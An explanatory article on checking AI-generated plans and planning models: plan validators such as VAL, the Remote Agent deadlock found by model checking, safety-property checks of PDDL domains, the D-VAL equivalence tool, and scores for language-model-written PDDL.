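A validator can also show how a plan fails. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) uses VAL to check whether plans that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models wrote between June and September 2026 are valid, and whether their actions are executable. Fast Downward then completes the plans. In the robot example, "pick, move" is executable but invalid because the ball never reaches the floor of room B, so Fast Downward would only have to add "drop". If a plan fails at the first step, it may have to replace the whole plan.

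The validator's report can also go back to the language model, which tries again. Howey and colleagues designed this cycle for human planners. If the validator is sound and the loop outputs only plans that pass, every plan it outputs is valid in the planning model, however unreliable the language model is. The 68% success rate doesn't show how many more tasks such a loop would solve, because it is a share of tasks, and the language model may fail repeatedly on the same ones.

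A loop that retries until VAL accepts a plan gives VAL's errors many more chances to let an invalid plan through. With a single plan, VAL's confusion between P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB) would matter only if that plan triggered it. A verified validator removes this risk for the problems it supports, except for errors in its parser and other unverified parts. But even with a perfect validator, the loop can't establish that a task has no solution. If every attempt fails, the user needs a tool that can prove unsolvability to find out whether to keep trying.

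## Checking the planning model: the Remote Agent and PDDL domains

A plan can be valid in a planning model that is wrong. In the robot-and-ball example, suppose the person writing the model forgot to make "move" delete the fact that the robot is in room A. A validator would then accept this plan:

| After | State |
|---|---|
| start | robot in A, ball in A, hand empty |
| move | robot in A, robot in B, ball in A, hand empty |
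| pick | robot in A, robot in B, holding ball |
| drop | robot in A, robot in B, ball in B, hand empty |

In this plan, the robot goes to room B, picks up a ball that is still in room A and puts it down in B. A real robot would reach for a ball that isn't there. VAL and the verified validators would correctly accept the plan, because they check it only against the model. The correct plan, "pick, move, drop", also passes, so trying it wouldn't expose the mistake in the model, and someone has to check the model to find it.

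### Errors found before the Remote Agent flew

In May 1999, an AI system called the Remote Agent controlled NASA's spacecraft Deep Space 1. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe its three parts in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A planner turned mission goals into a flexible plan, an executive carried out the plan by commanding the spacecraft's systems, and a diagnosis system called Livingstone detected failures and suggested repairs.

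The executive ran many tasks at once. One task might need the camera on while another needed it off, so each task first had to lock the conditions it needed in a shared table. Whenever the table or the spacecraft's state changed, a background program woke, compared the two, and interrupted any task whose condition no longer held.

In 1997, Havelund and colleagues modelled these operations for SPIN, the model checker that Merz used for the lift. They reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model, then checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends and that every task relying on a locked condition stops if that condition fails. They found five errors, four of which violated these properties. The fifth only made some code run twice.

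The team took about 12 person-weeks to build the model, and SPIN needed at most 20 seconds for a typical search. They found five errors, all of which were also in the real program, and the executive's programmers thought testing would probably have missed them. The model might have hidden other errors because the team simplified the code informally.

One of the five errors could make the background program miss a change. The program checked a counter for changes before going to sleep, and if a change came just after this check, the program went to sleep anyway. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the check and the sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

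### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of Monday 17 May. By 7 o'clock the next morning it had met 70% of the experiment's objectives, but then the executive stopped responding. Two of its tasks were each waiting for the other:

| Step | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks its counter and finds no new signal | |
| 2 | | signals the first task, then sleeps until it gets a reply |
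| 3 | sleeps until it gets a signal | |

The signal in step 2 came between the first task's check and its sleep, so the first task missed it and never replied. SPIN had exposed the same error two years earlier in a different part of the executive. The 1997 analysis couldn't have found this instance because the code didn't exist yet.

Tests on the ground hadn't found it either, because it depended on exact timing. The team had fixed 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months of testing, but McHale quotes Muscettola, of the experiment team, as saying that this one never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. The flight team identified the cause by Tuesday afternoon and met the remaining objectives in a six-hour run on Friday. They wrote a patch but didn't send it to the spacecraft, because they had done little testing on it and the deadlock was unlikely to recur.

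Havelund's group then tried to find the bug independently over a weekend. Half the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other half received those lines without being told where the suspected error was, and by Sunday morning they had modelled the important part in Java. They found the deadlock by checking this model with an early version of Java PathFinder, which translated Java programs into SPIN's language.

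This is good evidence that a model checker can diagnose a known failure quickly. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the bug before the flight, because they already knew that something had failed in the communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

To keep the Java model small, the group limited its event counter to the values 0, 1 and 2. Three new signals in a row would then look like none, so the model could contain errors that the real program didn't have. The group later built a tool that replaces the counters with yes/no facts, such as "the two counts are equal", and uses an automatic prover to ensure the result is a sound approximation of the original program.

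### From the executive to the planning model

These errors were in the program that carries out plans. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) reports that researchers also used model checking to validate the models behind the Remote Agent's planner and its diagnosis system. Cesta and colleagues' planner, MrSPOCK, drew up long-term plans for the European spacecraft Mars Express. Its model describes how the spacecraft's activities may follow one another and how they must fit its orbit. For example, maintenance lasts 90 minutes and must take place around the point farthest from Mars.

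The model doesn't contain every rule. Maintenance periods must be two to five orbits apart, but a separate part of MrSPOCK enforces this, so checking the model alone can't show that the plans obey the rule. Cesta and colleagues added checks of both the model and the finished plans, using the model checkers NuSMV and Uppaal.

A model checker can also look for undesirable plans. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) discusses a study by Smith and colleagues that used SPIN to check whether every plan would schedule five data-producing activities. The spacecraft could store four blocks of data, and two other activities could free space. SPIN found a sequence that ran both at the start, when there was nothing to clear. Four data-producing activities then filled the memory and left no room for a fifth.

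Shrinah and Eder object that no sound planner would return this sequence, because scheduling five such activities was also the planner's goal. Any finished plan therefore satisfies the property. The sequence still shows that a bad order can lead to a dead end, which would matter for a scheduler that commits to one activity at a time.

### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

To check a PDDL model with a model checker, someone first translates it into the checker's language. For the ball model, each of the six facts becomes a yes/no variable, and each action becomes a transition that can occur when its preconditions hold. The missing deletion then violates the property

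G ¬(robot in A ∧ robot in B),

and the single action "move" is a counterexample. In the correct model only five states are reachable, and the property holds in all of them.

Now take the correct model and require that the robot never be in room B while the ball is still in A:

G ¬(robot in B ∧ ball in A).

The model checker again returns "move". But if the goal is to have the ball in room B, no planner would start with this action, because the robot cannot go back to fetch the ball. If a designer responds by letting the robot move only when it holds the ball, the change does not help with this goal, and it prevents the robot from going to room B without the ball for other goals.

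Raimondi and colleagues, who developed the tool PDVer, used a planner instead of a model checker. According to Shrinah and Eder, the approach splits a temporal-logic property into "trap formulas", which test how each part of the property affects whether the whole is true. Shrinah and Eder object that this approach also ignores the original goal, since a planner might reach that goal without exercising the part being tested.

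Their own method looks for a run that both reaches the goal and violates the safety property. A model checker can do this by trying to prove

¬(F violation ∧ F goal)

in a version of the model where no action is possible once the goal holds. In the correct ball model, the only run that reaches the goal is "pick, move, drop". The ball has left room A before the robot enters B, so the proof succeeds. In the faulty model, "move, pick, drop" is a counterexample.

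A planner can do the same search. PDDL can express conditions on a whole plan, so the user can add the requirement that the violation occur at some point. The planner MIPS-XXL turns this requirement into extra facts that record whether the violation has happened. It counts the goal as reached only if those facts show the violation, so any plan it finds is a counterexample.

Shrinah and Eder tried both versions on a cave-diving problem from a planning competition. A diver uses one tank of oxygen for each swim between locations and one for each photograph. The goal is to photograph location L₁ and return to the surface. The diver counts as drowning if they are underwater, away from the entrance, and have no full tank in hand or nearby.

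| The run must contain a drowning and also | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| nothing else | prepare one tank, enter the water, swim to L₁ |
| the photograph | prepare two tanks, enter, swim to L₁, take the photograph |
| the photograph and the return, with further actions allowed | prepare four tanks, complete the job and surface, then dive again and swim to L₁ |
| the photograph and the return, with no further actions | none |

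Shrinah and Eder consider all three counterexamples irrelevant. The one with only the photograph still deserves attention, because a planner would return that plan to a user who forgot to include returning to the surface in the goal. The model is therefore safe for the full goal but not for every goal a user might plausibly enter.

### What "no plan found" proves

If the search was exhaustive, "no plan found" proves that no plan from this starting state to this goal violates the property. SPIN and MIPS-XXL both searched the cave problem exhaustively. If a planner runs out of time or memory, or skips states that look unpromising, the same message proves nothing, and the search can only falsify the property by finding a plan that violates it.

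An exhaustive search also finds nothing if the goal can't be reached. A cave model in which the diver can never enter the water would pass for that reason, so Shrinah and Eder first check that the goal is achievable. They also point out that their SPIN results depend on an unverified translation from PDDL.

Shrinah and Eder want to exclude plans with unnecessary steps, but stopping the model at the goal removes only the steps after it, so a counterexample may still contain unnecessary earlier steps. Suppose the robot could also return from room B to A. The search could then find "move, return, pick, move, drop", which violates the rule about the ball only because of the unnecessary first trip. Someone would have to check whether a reasonable planner would produce a plan with that detour. A proof doesn't have this problem, because it also covers plans with such detours.

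Each proof applies to a single goal, so a model used for 50 goals needs 50 checks. Including the goal can also make the search longer. When Shrinah and Eder placed a violation near the start of an artificial model, SPIN examined more states with the goal than without it, because it had to continue until it also reached the goal. In a model without violations, it examined fewer states with the goal than without it.

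### Testing whether two models are equivalent

Engineers often edit a planning model to make planners faster, and the new version should still solve the same problems. Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, present a tool that checks this. They define a model's **reach set**, written Γ, as all pairs of states such that some sequence of actions leads from the first to the second. Models D₁ and D₂ are **functionally equivalent** if there is a one-to-one renaming R of the predicates, the names that PDDL uses for facts, such that

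Γ(R(D₁), O) = Γ(D₂, O) for every set of objects O.

Equivalent models may have different plans. For example, the ball model could gain an action "fetch" that combines "pick" and "move". Adding "fetch" doesn't let the robot reach any new states, so the models are equivalent. A model without the deletion in "move" isn't equivalent to the original, because the robot can reach states in which it is in both rooms.

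D-VAL compares the two models' actions, because it has to cover every possible set of objects and so can't compare reach sets state by state. It first uses a planner to find and remove actions, like "fetch", that a sequence of other actions can replace. It then uses the SMT solver Z3 to look for a renaming that matches the remaining actions.

Shrinah and colleagues tested D-VAL on Mystery, a transport problem that its designers had disguised with random words. After some manual changes to fit the tool's requirements, D-VAL proved the disguised and undisguised versions equivalent. For example, it matched "overcome" to loading cargo, "succumb" to unloading it and "feast" to moving a vehicle.

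The researchers also ran 75 tests on altered versions of 13 competition models. D-VAL produced each result in less than 43 seconds, and some results showed that the researchers' expectations were wrong. For example, they deleted an action from a hiking model, expecting this to change what the model could do. D-VAL found the two versions equivalent because three other actions together had the same effect. The same states can still be reached, but some plans need more steps. D-VAL's definition of equivalence ignores plan length.

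If a model has several actions with similar effects, D-VAL can sometimes prove equivalence but can never refute it. A lift model is an example, because "up" and "down" both change the lift's floor. Four of the 13 models were of this kind, and the tool gave no verdict on the altered versions that weren't equivalent. D-VAL also requires both models to have the same number of predicates, which excludes some common ways of rewriting a model.

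Researchers also use D-VAL to test programs that learn planning models from examples. They generate plans from a hand-written model, have the program reconstruct the model from those plans, and compare the two models with D-VAL. This measures how well the program learns, but someone who needs to learn a model usually has no correct one to compare it with.

### Models written by language models

Language models can now write PDDL models from English descriptions. *PDDLCoder* (2026) grades the PDDL on four levels. At level 0 the PDDL has invalid syntax, at level 1 a planner finds no plan, at level 2 the plan can't be applied, and at level 3 the plan can be applied and solves the problem.

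*UniDomain* (2025) builds models from recorded robot demonstrations and has a language model write five test problems for each. If a planner solves fewer than three, its error messages go back to the language model for another attempt. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also filters by solvability. It describes a collection of about 1.7 million pairs of English text and PDDL. A planner could solve the PDDL in only about 460,000 of them (27%).

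Finding a plan is weak evidence that a model is correct. If preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, forgetting to delete a fact in an action's effects can only allow more plans. A solvable problem stays solvable, so a solvability test can't detect the mistake.

Other measures compare the generated model with a correct reference. *Agent2World* (2025) reports how similar the two texts are, along with an F1 score for details such as preconditions and effects. F1 combines the share of generated details that are correct with the share of correct details that the generated model includes. The mistake in the ball model omits one of the eight effects and adds no wrong ones, so the F1 is 93% when all effects are counted together.

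Such comparisons can also penalise a correct model. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) points out that a language model often chooses different names and that there may be several correct ways to simplify a problem. The researchers therefore used VAL and a planner for the first checks and asked human experts to review the rest. D-VAL could handle different names but not a different number of predicates.

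A third approach is to test each model's plans in the other model. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) uses VAL to calculate the share of each model's plans that are valid in the other, and averages the two shares to get a score. If few of the reference model's plans are valid in the generated model, this suggests that the generated model is too strict. If few of the generated model's plans are valid in the reference, this suggests that it is too permissive. *SPAR* (2025) runs similar checks on models for flying robots and reports that relevant examples in the prompt improved both results considerably.

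These checks would give very different impressions of the faulty ball model:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the syntax valid? | yes |
| Does a planner find a plan? | yes |
| F1 score for effects | 93% |
| Reference plans valid in the faulty model | 1 of 1 |
| Faulty model's three-step plans valid in the reference | 1 of 2 |
| Is it functionally equivalent to the reference? | no |

Oswald and colleagues' score would be 75% if the planner listed only the two three-step plans, but 50.5% if it listed 100 plans, because all the others contain repeated moves or the wrong order. The score therefore depends on the number of plans listed as well as on the mistake.

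Oswald and colleagues tested three language models on eight planning domains, with 20 attempts at each. They compared the first drafts of the planning models with the results of six ways of giving the language model feedback. Some feedback came from VAL, when a plan known to work failed in the generated planning model. The rest named a group of actions and stated that every plan must include at least one of them.

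| Language model | Average score: no feedback | Average score: best feedback | Perfect scores: no feedback | Perfect scores: best feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 44% | 51% | 13 of 160 | 22 of 160 |
| gpt-5-nano | 46% | 66% | 30 of 160 | 46 of 160 |
| gpt-5-mini | 54% | 72% | 17 of 160 | 35 of 160 |

Feedback clearly helped, but even the best combination produced a perfect score in fewer than a third of the attempts. Newer and larger language models may do better. When gpt-5-mini received both kinds of feedback and the program searched for the most useful messages, it achieved a perfect score at least once in every domain. In one domain, however, it did so in only one of 20 attempts, and a user without a reference model wouldn't know which attempt to keep. A perfect score also doesn't prove equivalence, because it covers a limited number of plans for five problems.

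Neither kind of feedback would correct the faulty ball model, because the known plan, "pick, move, drop", is valid in it and all its plans include the three necessary actions. Only the last two checks in that model's table of results reveal the mistake, and both require a correct reference. But someone who knows that a robot can't be in two rooms at once can write that down as a safety property without having a correct model, and a model checker will then find the mistake after a single action.
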